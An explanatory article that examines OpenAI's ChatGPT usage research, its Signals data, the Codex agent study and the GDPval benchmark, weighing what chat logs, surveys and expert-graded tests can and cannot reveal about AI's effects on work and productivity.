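# OpenAI's usage studies and economic research as evidence on AI's economic impact

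## The 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT

OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes, edits or codes on request. Since 2024 it has employed a chief economist, whose team studies how people use the product and what that use may mean for the economy. The team works from chat logs, the company's stored records of what users typed and what the system answered. Much other research on AI adoption relies on surveys, in which people describe their own habits imperfectly. Logs avoid that problem and cover an enormous number of chats. But they contain only requests and replies, while governments, firms and workers mostly want to know about output, employment and pay. Estimating those from logs requires assumptions that the logs can't supply, however many there are.

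OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, is a professor of business and public policy at Duke University. OpenAI appointed him on October 22, 2024. He had overseen how the Biden White House carried out the $52 billion CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, and had earlier been chief economist of the US Department of Commerce. OpenAI (2024) asked him to study growth, job creation and longer-term labor market trends, and wanted the research to help spread AI's benefits widely.

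*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), the best-known work from Chatterji's team, appeared in September 2025 as a working paper of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organization through which American economists circulate findings for comment before any peer review. The study followed the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025 and sorted a large sample of messages by purpose. Six of the seven authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, including Tom Cunningham, who has since left the company. The other was David Deming, a Harvard labor economist. He told the Harvard Gazette (*The fear*, 2025) that Chatterji proposed the project when Deming came to OpenAI's headquarters to present other research. Deming has since said on his podcast that no AI lab has ever paid him.

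### From messages to percentages

The main sample consists of randomly selected messages that people on the Free, Plus and Pro plans sent between May 2024 and June 2025. Descriptions of its size vary because some writers count messages and others count conversations. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives both counts, with 1.58 million messages from more than 1.1 million conversations.

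An OpenAI tool called Privacy Filter first removed personal details from the messages. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes it as a model that can tell a famous scientist's biography from a private person's contact details. A classifier, in this case a version of GPT-5 with written instructions, then sorted the messages into a fixed set of categories. The researchers received the category labels and never saw the text.

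In his newsletter, Forked Lightning, Deming writes that the classifier labeled one message at a time but could use up to ten earlier messages as context. Some people keep a single long conversation that jumps between topics, so one label for the whole conversation would blur them together. But a message such as "make it shorter" often means nothing without the messages before it. The classifier had no information about the user's job or education.

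Five classifiers labeled each message by whether it was part of paid work, which of 24 topics it concerned, what the user intended, how satisfied the user seemed, and which work activity it matched. An appendix contains most of the instructions, and a programmer, cipherself (2025), collected them in *openai-classifier-prompts*. The work classifier is given a short instruction to judge whether the last message seems likely to relate to "doing some work/employment", with one example of each answer: rewriting an HR complaint is work, and asking whether ice reduces pimples is not. The same question about ice from a beautician at work would presumably also be classified as non-work.

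The authors devised their own three categories of user intent. *Asking* covers requests for information or advice that would help the user be better informed or make better decisions, such as what to look for in a health plan. *Doing* covers requests for output that the model mainly creates, such as a redrafted email or a piece of code. *Expressing* covers everything else. In Deming's economic interpretation, Doing yields output that a user can use in a production process, Asking supports decisions, and Expressing has little or no economic content.

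The work activities come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people do in each occupation. Its compilers collect this information from workers, employers and trained observers, then group thousands of specific tasks into broader levels. The classifier picked one of 332 Intermediate Work Activities, mid-level categories such as "Read documents or materials to inform work processes", or answered that none applied. The authors then grouped these into O*NET's 41 Generalized Work Activities. A match does not mean that the user was at work. For example, the classifier's instructions include a sample answer that assigns a work activity to the query "french revolution causes", which a student might type when studying for a test.

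To learn who the users were, the team used a data clean room, a closed system in which researchers run pre-approved queries on linked data and see only totals for large groups. An outside vendor held the linked records of education and employment, according to the HBS AI Institute at Harvard Business School. No result could describe fewer than 100 users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. These protections remove some detail, and several cells in the paper's table of occupations contain only an X.

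The study excludes business, enterprise and education accounts, as well as minors and people who use ChatGPT without logging in. It also excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and software that uses OpenAI's models through the API. The lack of company accounts matters most for the economic questions, because when a firm buys accounts for its staff, their work messages drop out of the consumer data while their personal messages stay in.

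### What the messages were about

Chatterji and colleagues report that by July 2025, 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, and that users were about 10% of the world's adults. That is roughly 26 messages per user per week, about seven of them related to work.

The shift away from work drew the most attention. Between June 2024 and June 2025, work messages grew 3.4 times and all other messages 8 times. For every 100 messages at the start, 47 were for work and 53 were not. A year later, those had grown to 160 and 424, so work made up 27% of the total. Work use had more than tripled, though a reader who saw only its share fall from 47% to 27% could easily think it had declined. Based on the Harvard Gazette's figure of 2.6 billion messages a day, work messages rose from a little over 200 million a day to about 700 million.

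Deming writes that more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work use occurred within groups of users who had signed up at the same time, so new, less professional users cannot account for most of it. People used ChatGPT for more private matters the longer they stayed. Some may also have moved their work to an employer's account, which would look the same in these data.

Three topics made up nearly four-fifths of all messages. *Practical Guidance*, which includes tutoring, how-to advice and health questions, accounted for 28.3%, *Writing* for 28.1%, and *Seeking Information*, the category closest to web search, for 21.3%. Tutoring and teaching alone accounted for 10.2%. Within Writing, editing the user's own text (10.6% of all messages) and translation (4.5%) together made up a larger share than writing from scratch. Programming accounted for 4.2% of messages, far less than Deming had expected,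 and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. An earlier *Harvard Business Review* article, based on posts in online forums, had ranked therapy and companionship first. The chat records are clearly better evidence here, because people who post about their chatbot are an unrepresentative sample of users.

Like work messages, Technical Help messages grew in number even as their share fell. The group, which contains programming, went from nearly 12% of messages to 5% in a year, but total volume grew almost sixfold, so the number of Technical Help messages more than doubled. Programmers may also have switched to tools built for code, as one of Deming's readers suggested.

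OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, the company's announcement of the study, reports that Asking averaged 49% of messages over the whole period, Doing 40% and Expressing 11%. Asking and Doing were level in mid-2024, but Asking had reached 52% by July 2025. At work, Doing is more common than Asking. It makes up 56% of work messages and Writing about 40%, according to a companion article from United Nations University. Requests to produce or change text make up about 35% of work messages by themselves.

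The authors inferred users' gender from their first names. In early 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch, about 80% of weekly users had typically male names. Among names the authors could classify, the typically feminine share rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. By May 2025, adoption was growing more than four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest, though a country with few users can have a high growth rate by adding relatively few more.

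Work use was more common among educated people in well-paid professions. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, quotes the paper as finding that work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree, 46% from those with one and 48% from those with graduate education. All three are well above the 27% for all consumer messages in mid-2025. Part of the gap may arise because the figures average over a year when the work share was falling. The rest suggests that people whose education a vendor can look up are not typical ChatGPT users. Comparisons between occupations have the same problem because they use the same linked records.

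Those comparisons produced the finding that surprised Deming most, that very different professions use ChatGPT in similar ways. Five of O*NET's 41 general activities covered nearly half of messages, and the top two were documenting or recording information, and making decisions and solving problems. Making decisions and solving problems ranked first or second in every occupational group with enough data to rank two activities. In sales it ranked above selling or influencing others, and among educators documenting information ranked above teaching. eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview* (2025) puts the share of work use that involves handling information or supporting decisions at about 81%. Deming may be right about the professions, but the similarity may also arise because people can do only certain parts of a job through a text box, and because a classifier with no information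 about the writer may label a nurse's memo and a lawyer's memo the same way.

### How good the labels are

With well over a million messages, sampling error is less than a tenth of a percentage point on a share such as Asking's 49%. The remaining uncertainty is about whether the messages were labeled correctly. Nobody on the team could read the real messages, so the researchers tested the classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats, by comparing the model's labels with those of human raters. *Breaking News* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) notes that users opted into WildChat in return for free access to ChatGPT. These volunteers may write differently from other ChatGPT users.

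The usual yardstick for such tests is Cohen's kappa, which corrects the agreement between two raters for luck. If p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e the share on which they would agree by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one category is much larger than the others. Suppose two raters each label 27% of messages as work. If they assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 61% of messages (0.27² + 0.73²). An actual agreement of 85% therefore gives a kappa of only 0.62. Variants of kappa work for more than two raters.

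A critical blog post, Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports how well the human raters agreed with one another on a test of 149 conversations. Kappa was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for interaction quality, the label for how satisfied the user seemed. If raters would match on topic a fifth of the time by chance, a kappa of 0.46 means they matched on about 57% of conversations. A kappa of 0.13 means they agreed about the user's satisfaction only slightly more often than chance. With only 149 conversations, an agreement rate of 80% would have a margin of error of more than six percentage points either way.

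Deming has defended the classifiers by pointing out that the human raters agreed with the model more than they agreed with one another. If a right answer exists and people miss it at random, a more accurate judge will agree with each of them more often than they agree among themselves. So the model is probably no worse than a typical human rater. This argument doesn't apply where the category itself is vague, because then there is no right answer.

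Thoughtful Technologist also tried the instructions and got odd results. A conversation entirely about work that ended in a casual remark was classified as non-work. A question about how to make an email look more professional counted as Asking, though the user plainly wanted a better email, and a terse query about a software setting counted as Doing. The blogger suspects that the growth of non-work use might be a product of such errors.

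For the work label that suspicion looks weak, and a little algebra shows why. Let p be the true share of work messages, a the chance that the classifier recognizes a work message, and b the chance that it wrongly flags some other message as work. The measured share is then

q = b + (a − b)p

and any change in p shows up multiplied by (a − b), which is less than 1. With a at 85% and b at 10%, a true fall from 47% to 27% would register as a fall from about 45% to 30%. Steady errors shrink a trend. To create one, the errors would have to change over the year, for instance if people at work came to type in shorter and chattier fragments. That is possible, but nobody has shown it.

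The boundary between Asking and Doing is less reliable, because a sensible person could put many messages on either side and because the level matters here as well as the trend. The original messages remain inside OpenAI, but the classification instructions are public, so other researchers can examine the boundary. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reran the instructions on Australian WildChat messages. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), an outside study of donated chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, gave each conversation the majority label of its messages. It used five turns of context instead of ten messages, and checked the labels against its own human raters.

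### The case for decision support

Chatterji and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT provides economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. They note that Asking is the most common intent and has been growing faster than Doing, and OpenAI adds that users rate it highly. They also find that making decisions and solving problems is among the top uses across occupations, and that work use is heaviest among educated professionals, for whom a better decision is presumably worth the most. Deming connects the argument to a model by the economists Ide and Talamas, which separates AI that performs tasks as a co-worker from AI that helps people solve problems they could not solve alone. Studies that measure only which job tasks a machine can perform would miss the value of this second kind of AI.

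The evidence supports some parts of this account better than others. Asking is the most common category because of private use, while at work people mostly use ChatGPT to produce text. The claim about knowledge-intensive jobs therefore depends more on the O*NET labels than on the intent labels. Human raters agreed less on satisfaction than on any other label, which weakens the claim that users rate Asking highly to the extent that it depends on the satisfaction classifier.

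Neither intent nor satisfaction measures output, and a satisfied user may have received a wrong answer that sounded confident. The value of advice is roughly how much it improves the odds of a right decision, multiplied by what is at stake, and a chat record contains neither quantity. It also doesn't show what the person would have done without ChatGPT, such as search the web, ask a colleague or guess, which is the comparison an economist would want. A request to shorten an email and a request that helps a company correct its pricing strategy each count as one message. "Doing" messages are no easier to value, since a report that ChatGPT drafts in a minute adds nothing to output if nobody reads it, and time saved at work raises output only if the worker uses it to produce something.

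The authors argue that AI's effect on home production, the unpaid work people do for themselves, is similar in scale to its effect on paid work and possibly larger. They cite an estimate of consumer surplus, the difference between the most people would pay for something and its price. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson put this surplus at roughly $97 billion for Americans in 2024, compared with about $7 billion in US revenue from generative AI for the four main companies (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025). Hardly any of the surplus enters GDP, because it goes to users who pay little or nothing.

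*What is Generative AI Worth?*, a newer working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, shows how economists arrive at such a number. It uses online choice experiments with representative samples of US adults to estimate how much people would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average was $98 in July 2025. Multiplying that by 12 months and 98 million adult users gives about $116 billion a year. The same calculation for March 2026, with an average of $124.50 and 115 million users, gives $172 billion. The medians were far lower, at $3.40 in July 2025 and $11.40 in March 2026. If every user had valued the tools at the median, the totals would have been about $4 billion and $16 billion, so most of the surplus belongs to a minority who say they would want a great deal of money. The estimate concerns how much better off people feel, so it could be entirely right even if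 measured output and wages had not changed.

In Nextgov's *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers* (2025), Chatterji said that ChatGPT currently complements workers rather than substituting for them. The usage records are compatible with that, but they would also be compatible with one analyst using ChatGPT to do the work that two did before, because they wouldn't show the analyst who left. Deming was more modest, telling the Harvard Gazette that the pattern of use was "more wholesome and practical" than he had expected. He said it was probably a disappointment to anyone who thinks that AI is taking over the world and "not a very good story for those predicting huge productivity gains."

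## What chat records can and cannot show about work

The data in the 2025 study end in summer 2025. In 2026 OpenAI began regularly publishing similar figures under the name OpenAI Signals, which anyone may download and reuse. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) draws on a sample of messages sent from July 2024 to September 2026 on the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. It gives the share of messages about work, their topics, the split between Asking, Doing and Expressing, and differences by age and by whether users' first names are typically masculine or feminine. A map ranks countries by messages per person. The data still exclude company accounts and Codex, so OpenAI warns that they probably underrepresent business and technical use.

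On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published *ChatGPT's expanding world of work*, which added far more detail about work by covering 165 of O*NET's 332 Intermediate Work Activities in nearly 100 countries. Rijo reports in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions* (2026) that making decisions and solving problems accounted for 21.6% of American work messages in early 2026, ahead of thinking creatively at 15.6%. OpenAI's main finding was that work use is spreading across activities. In the 74 countries with data for all seven quarters, the average share of work messages for the ten most common activities fell from 56.0% in early 2025 to 51.1% in the third quarter of 2026.

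Part of that spread may reflect programmers moving to Codex, which the data don't include. In the US, the category that covers programming fell from 11.7% to 6.7% of work messages in the year to early 2026.

The overall level of work use is also hard to measure. *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026) reports that work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer messages in the Signals data. In the 2025 study, the share fell from 47% to 27% by mid-2025. Work use may have recovered after mid-2025, but OpenAI may also have changed how it samples or labels messages.

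### From message shares to productivity

Even a perfectly measured share of messages doesn't measure economic effect. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to show what is missing. Deming, one of the four economists who wrote it, also co-wrote the 2025 study and the October dataset, *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), so this criticism of chat records comes partly from someone who helped produce them.

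The model treats the economy as a set of tasks. For each task t, let ω be its share of all work, a the adoption rate (the fraction of workers doing the task who use AI for it), and g the productivity gain where they use it. Then

productivity gain = Σ ωₜ aₜ gₜ

If a task makes up 2% of all work, half the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 20% more productive at it, using AI for that task raises the economy's productivity by 0.2%.

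A chat share, the fraction of all messages that concern a task, has different ingredients. With m for the number of messages that each use takes,

chat shareₜ = ωₜ aₜ mₜ / Σ ωⱼ aⱼ mⱼ

The message count m has replaced the gain g. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose workers use AI for only two tasks, which are equally common and have the same adoption rate. Fixing a spreadsheet takes nine messages, while drafting a report takes one.

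| Task | Share of all work | Adoption rate | Messages per use | Chat share | Gain where used | Added to productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing spreadsheets | 10% | 40% | 9 | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |
| Drafting reports | 10% | 40% | 1 | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |

Spreadsheets produce nine times as many messages as reports but add only a third as much to productivity. A better AI model could make the records even more misleading. If it fixed the spreadsheet in three messages instead of nine, spreadsheets' share of messages would fall from 90% to 75%, even though AI had become more useful for them.

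Rearranging the two formulas shows what a researcher would have to add to chat shares to get a productivity estimate:

productivity gain = M × Σ (chat shareₜ × gₜ / mₜ)

Here M is the number of messages workers send for each unit of work done in the whole economy. M is necessary because chat shares add up to 100% whether one worker in a hundred uses AI or all of them do. OpenAI can count messages to its own products but not to its competitors'. It could estimate m from its logs if it could tell where one use ends and the next begins. Estimating the gain g requires other evidence, such as experiments or workers' reports of time saved.

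The model is deliberately simple, and it adds up gains as if tasks did not depend on one another. If a lawyer drafts contracts twice as fast but the client still takes as long to approve them, the firm may complete no more deals.

### Checking the records against a survey

Bick and colleagues estimated adoption rates with the Real-Time Population Survey, a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. They used four waves between August 2025 and May 2026, each with about 5,000 respondents. Workers typed their job title, then saw the ten most important O*NET activities for that occupation. They ticked the ones they performed, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. Chat records can't show what fraction of workers use AI, but this survey can because it includes people who don't use it.

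By May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs. Adoption was highest for reading documents to gather technical information, at 61.3%, and exceeded 50% for fewer than 3% of tasks. For nearly every task, many people do the same work without AI. The economists call this pattern "widespread but shallow".

The economists then compared how AI use was distributed across tasks in the survey and in OpenAI's 2025 data. Across the 332 Intermediate Work Activities, the correlation was only 0.11, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The rank correlation was 0.40. It compares only the order of the activities, which gives less weight to a few huge categories. When the economists grouped activities into broader categories, the correlation rose to 0.54 and 0.58.

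Some individual gaps were large. "Edit written materials or documents" accounted for 15.1% of use in OpenAI's data and 0.1% in the survey, while "Direct organizational operations" accounted for 0.0% and 4.1%, respectively.

Noise in the survey can't explain most of this, because adoption rates for tasks in one wave correlated at about 0.75 with those in another. Chat records also differed between companies. The economists examined data from Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot as well, and the correlation between any two of the four sources was below 0.4.

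Bick and colleagues think that much of the mismatch between the chat records and the survey comes from the classifiers, which are given the text of a chat but usually not the user's occupation. An O*NET task combines a basic activity with its purpose in a particular job. A lawyer revising a brief and a scientist revising a paper are both editing, but O*NET treats the first as part of preparing legal documents and the second as part of writing up research. Without the user's occupation, a classifier tends to pick the generic label. A manager who directs operations partly by writing memos would presumably be classified under editing too. This would explain why the ten largest tasks make up 46% to 61% of use in the chat records but only 22% in the survey. Some mismatch would remain even with perfect labels, because tasks differ in messages per use and the ChatGPT data come from an earlier period.

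The survey can miss editing, though, because only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O*NET lists that task. An accountant who uses ChatGPT every day to polish letters may find nothing about editing among the ten options. Neither the 0.1% nor the 15.1% is therefore a true figure for editing. The chat label describes what the person was doing with ChatGPT, while the survey answer describes which part of the job it served. When an earlier wave of the survey asked about basic activities instead, writing came first, as it did among work messages in the ChatGPT study.

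The survey also relies on workers' own accounts. They may forget some uses or not notice AI built into other software, so the economists treat their adoption rates as a lower bound. The survey records whether someone does a task but not how many hours it takes. The economists recruit respondents from a commercial online panel and weight the answers to match the population. The survey is still much better evidence than message shares for ω and a in the productivity formula.

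### Who is in the records

Even with correct labels, the people who use a chatbot aren't a random sample of workers. This matters for research on jobs because some exposure scores, which estimate how much AI could affect each occupation's work, now include chat shares. Researchers commonly use exposure scores to test whether employment has changed more in occupations with high scores.

Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, tested how much the choice of platform changes the estimated effect of AI on employment. They took an existing AI exposure score, which combines ratings of what AI can do with each occupation's share of conversations, and swapped in ten different sets of conversation data from Claude and Copilot. They kept everything else the same, including the employment data, which came from 13.1 million observations in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The estimated effect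 on employment after 2022 varied by a factor of 1.9. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest consumer data from Claude, and 0.22 points using the latest. Replacing Claude's consumer data with its enterprise data reversed the sign of the estimate.

Chat records overrepresent some occupations and underrepresent others. People in computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4% of American employment, but their fields account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise ones. Food preparation workers make up 8.8% of employment, but their field accounts for 0.7% of conversations. Yin and Ogut corrected for this by dividing each occupation's score by how overrepresented it was, a factor of about nine for computing. With Anthropic's data, the estimated employment effect then shrank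 by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. With data from Microsoft, whose users more closely resemble the workforce, it shrank by 42% and remained statistically significant.

Collecting more conversations from the same users would only measure the wrong population more precisely. The correction adjusts for the mix of occupations but not for differences within each occupation, and programmers who use Claude may do different work from programmers who don't.

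Yin and Ogut didn't test OpenAI's data, so their result applies to ChatGPT only by analogy. ChatGPT's huge user base may well resemble the workforce more than Claude's does, which would make the bias smaller. But Signals' consumer data excludes company accounts, and with Claude, the choice between consumer and company data was enough to turn a negative effect positive.

### Occupations, companies and agents

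OpenAI's later research fills some of these gaps. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) studies people who gave their occupation when signing up for ChatGPT Business, a plan for companies. It uses a sample of more than 800,000 work messages that these people sent from their individual accounts, each matched to an O*NET activity.

Chin and Richmond labeled an activity generic if it resembled work common to most occupations, and added some activities by hand, including editing. Generic messages made up 61.5% of the total. Another 21.8% matched the user's own occupation and 16.8% matched a different one, so 43.5% of non-generic messages fell outside the user's occupation. The size of the generic group supports Bick and colleagues' diagnosis, because most work messages provide little information about the user's job.

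The 43.5% figure is harder to interpret. The researchers knew each user's occupation, but the procedure they describe labels each message from its text and up to nine earlier messages, and uses the occupation only afterward. A designer's request for help with a flyer could therefore be labeled as marketing, although designing flyers is an ordinary part of the job. Three-quarters of designers' non-generic messages counted as work from another occupation, which seems more likely to reflect overlapping categories than designers spending most of their time on other people's jobs. The sample may also exaggerate the pattern if people with a company account use it for their core work and their personal account for odd jobs.

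The chat records also lack a comparison with the time before AI. Salespeople, for example, made their own slides long before ChatGPT, so a salesperson using it to make slides isn't evidence that AI changed who does that work. Chin and Richmond acknowledge that they can't tell how people would have divided their work without AI, or whether anyone used what the model produced.

OpenAI's September follow-up, *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026), found that people return to some of these outside tasks more than others. Repetition is better evidence than a single message that a job is changing, since people try many things once. But repetition still shows a habit of using AI, not a new duty, and OpenAI says only that jobs could broaden if such activities become regular responsibilities.

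OpenAI now tracks companies' adoption by industry and business function in a separate release, Enterprise Signals. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) reports that the number of requests businesses made to large reasoning models tripled in seven months. The most detailed evidence on company accounts comes from a study of Codex. Codex is an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by opening files, running programs and checking the results.

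Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. All six authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. Growth was fastest among people who are not software developers, but it started from a low base. Over four weeks in mid-2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of users on company accounts and nearly everyone at OpenAI.

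The study found that between November 2025 and June 2026, the monthly number of tokens (small chunks of text) that ChatGPT and Codex generated rose 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role and more than 50-fold for the median researcher. These were OpenAI's own employees. They had unlimited use of the tools, as well as training sessions and colleagues who build the tools, so the figures don't describe lawyers or researchers in general.

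Token counts don't measure output in the economic sense, although Johnston and colleagues use the word "output" for both. An agent generates tokens when it plans, tests its work and starts again after a mistake. If an agent makes five attempts at revising a contract and returns the same two pages a chatbot would have produced in one, it uses more tokens, but the law firm still has one contract. Johnston and colleagues attribute part of the growth in tokens to the switch from chatbots to agents. To show a rise in output, they would need a count of contracts completed or disputes settled, along with some measure of quality.

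The paper's estimates of task size come closer to what an economist would want. A classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. This is good evidence that people are handing over larger jobs. But the classifier estimated the size of each request, so a request for a day's work counts the same whether the agent succeeds or fails. Even when the agent succeeds, the result may not be more finished work. The paper cites research on coding tools by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, in which later human steps remained bottlenecks.

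Agents make message counts even less useful, because one instruction to Codex can replace an hour of back and forth with a chatbot. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users and messages to become less informative as agents spread, and suggest tracking task difficulty, running time and what agents produce.

### What official surveys add

Census Bureau surveys sample the whole population, so unlike company records, they cover people who use a competitor's chatbot and people who use none. Yin and Ogut point to the bureau's Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey, which measures AI use nationally. The bureau's monthly Current Population Survey collects data on employment, hours and earnings, none of which appear in a chat log. It also included questions about computer use between 1984 and 2003, and Bick and colleagues modeled their AI questions on those.

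Yin and Ogut note that worker surveys cover tasks in less depth than platform logs, and that each survey round is often too small to give reliable rates for detailed occupations. A person who ticks a box for AI use might ask one question a week or run an agent all day. Company records capture that difference exactly, without relying on anyone's memory, and can show a change in use within days of a new product's release.

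Neither OpenAI's chat records nor a Census survey alone can trace how AI use leads to a worker's job loss. If a paralegal loses a job because colleagues now draft documents with ChatGPT, the survey can record the unemployment but not the drafting. OpenAI's records contain the colleagues' drafts and perhaps a few messages in which the paralegal asks for help with a résumé.

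## GDPval, a test of models on professional tasks

Chat records and surveys can measure AI use only after it has happened. In September 2025, the same month as the first ChatGPT usage study, OpenAI released GDPval, a test meant to give earlier evidence. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's on the same task. The test is named after gross domestic product. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that adoption rates and GDP growth are lagging indicators, since technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread. A direct test could show that a model writes good legal briefs before any law firm changes how it works. In the productivity formula, such a test provides evidence about the gain where workers use AI, but not about how many workers use it.

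### How OpenAI built the test

The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, label every O*NET task as digital or not, and kept an occupation if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by importance, relevance and frequency. This left 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) lists lawyers, accountants and software developers among them, but also registered nurses, concierges and police supervisors, who do much of their work away from a computer.

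Professionals from these occupations, with an average of 14 years of experience, wrote the tasks. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work the professional produced. Reviewers checked each task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation. OpenAI published the requests and files for 220 of them, five per occupation, and bases its scores on these.

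An industrial engineer quoted in the paper describes redesign tasks that came with specified components and drawings with precise measurements. A good answer had to account for visibility and walking distance. A nurse describes tasks that required listening closely to a physician's words and turning them into an accurate, professionally formatted document. The median published task would take a professional five hours, and a few would take up to 100 hours.

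### How experts graded the work

Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 judgments per model. But there were only 220 tasks, so the margin of error on a model's score could be as large as six or seven percentage points either way. Patwardhan and colleagues also report scores by occupation, but each occupation has only five tasks, which is far too few for a reliable score.

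The expert graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. A grader with strong feelings for or against AI could have let these clues affect their judgment.

Two experts who graded the same work agreed 71% of the time. OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5, which agreed with experts 66% of the time. Some of this agreement is luck, as with the labels in the ChatGPT study. The measure gives half credit when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner, and two graders who picked winners by flipping coins would score 50%. Experts beat that by 21 points and the automated grader by 16, about a quarter less. The automated grader was also less reliable on work by OpenAI's stronger models, which fits earlier evidence that models favor their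 own output. OpenAI offers it as a cheap approximation and doesn't use it to replace the experts.

### The scores

In September 2025 the best model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. GPT-5's win rate in the paper's cost analysis was 39.0%. GPT-4o, released about 15 months before the test, won or tied 13.7% of the time, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Patwardhan and colleagues conclude that the best models were approaching experts in quality. The models were a little further from matching experts than the 47.6% rate implies, because ties count in the model's favor. If graders called a tie 10% of the time, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score 55%.

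Claude did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. Appearance affected the scores. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares before researchers used a longer prompt that told the model to inspect its files before submitting them. The new prompt eliminated the squares and raised GPT-5's win rate by five points.

Newer scores are harder to compare with professionals' work. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 without a GDPval score, as EconoTimes noted in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, emphasized tests of mathematics, abstract puzzles and computer use.

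Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval. On its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* in early June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1890 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 1769. These are Elo scores, which rate competitors by their results against one another. On the usual Elo scale, a 121-point lead means winning about two in three comparisons. The scores don't measure how often either model would match a professional.

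### What human review does to the savings

OpenAI claimed in its announcement of GDPval that models could do the tasks about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. It also warned that these figures covered only the model's running time and the fee for running it. They left out the time and expense of having someone check the work and redo it if it isn't good enough.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimated what happens when a professional tries the model once, reviews the result and starts over if it falls short. Let M be the time the model takes, R the time for review, H the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate. Then

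expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H

The professional's average time was 404 minutes and review took 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, so it needed about 4.5 minutes, and its win rate was 39%. That gives

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves 44 minutes out of 404, or 11%. The same calculation for cost gives $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307 instead of $361, a saving of 15%. The table shows the paper's results for four OpenAI models as ratios of the professional's unaided time and cost to the time and cost with the model.

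| Model | Win rate | Speed, model alone | Speed, with review and redoing | Cheapness, model alone | Cheapness, with review and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327x | 0.87x | 5,172x | 0.90x |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186x | 1.02x | 1,265x | 1.06x |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161x | 1.08x | 480x | 1.13x |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90x | 1.12x | 474x | 1.18x |

The most useful of the four models had the worst raw multiples for speed and cost. GPT-4o was the fastest and cheapest, but a professional who used it would have lost time because its work often had to be redone. With these review times, a model has to succeed on about 28% of tasks to save any time. Even a model that always succeeded would make the professional only 3.6 times faster, because the 109 minutes of review would remain.

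The price of running the model therefore has little effect on the expected cost of a GDPval task. Zhu (2026) found in *The Price of Intelligence* that the price of AI per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token got cheaper. But even if GPT-5 had cost ten times as much, the expected cost would have risen only from $307 to $314.

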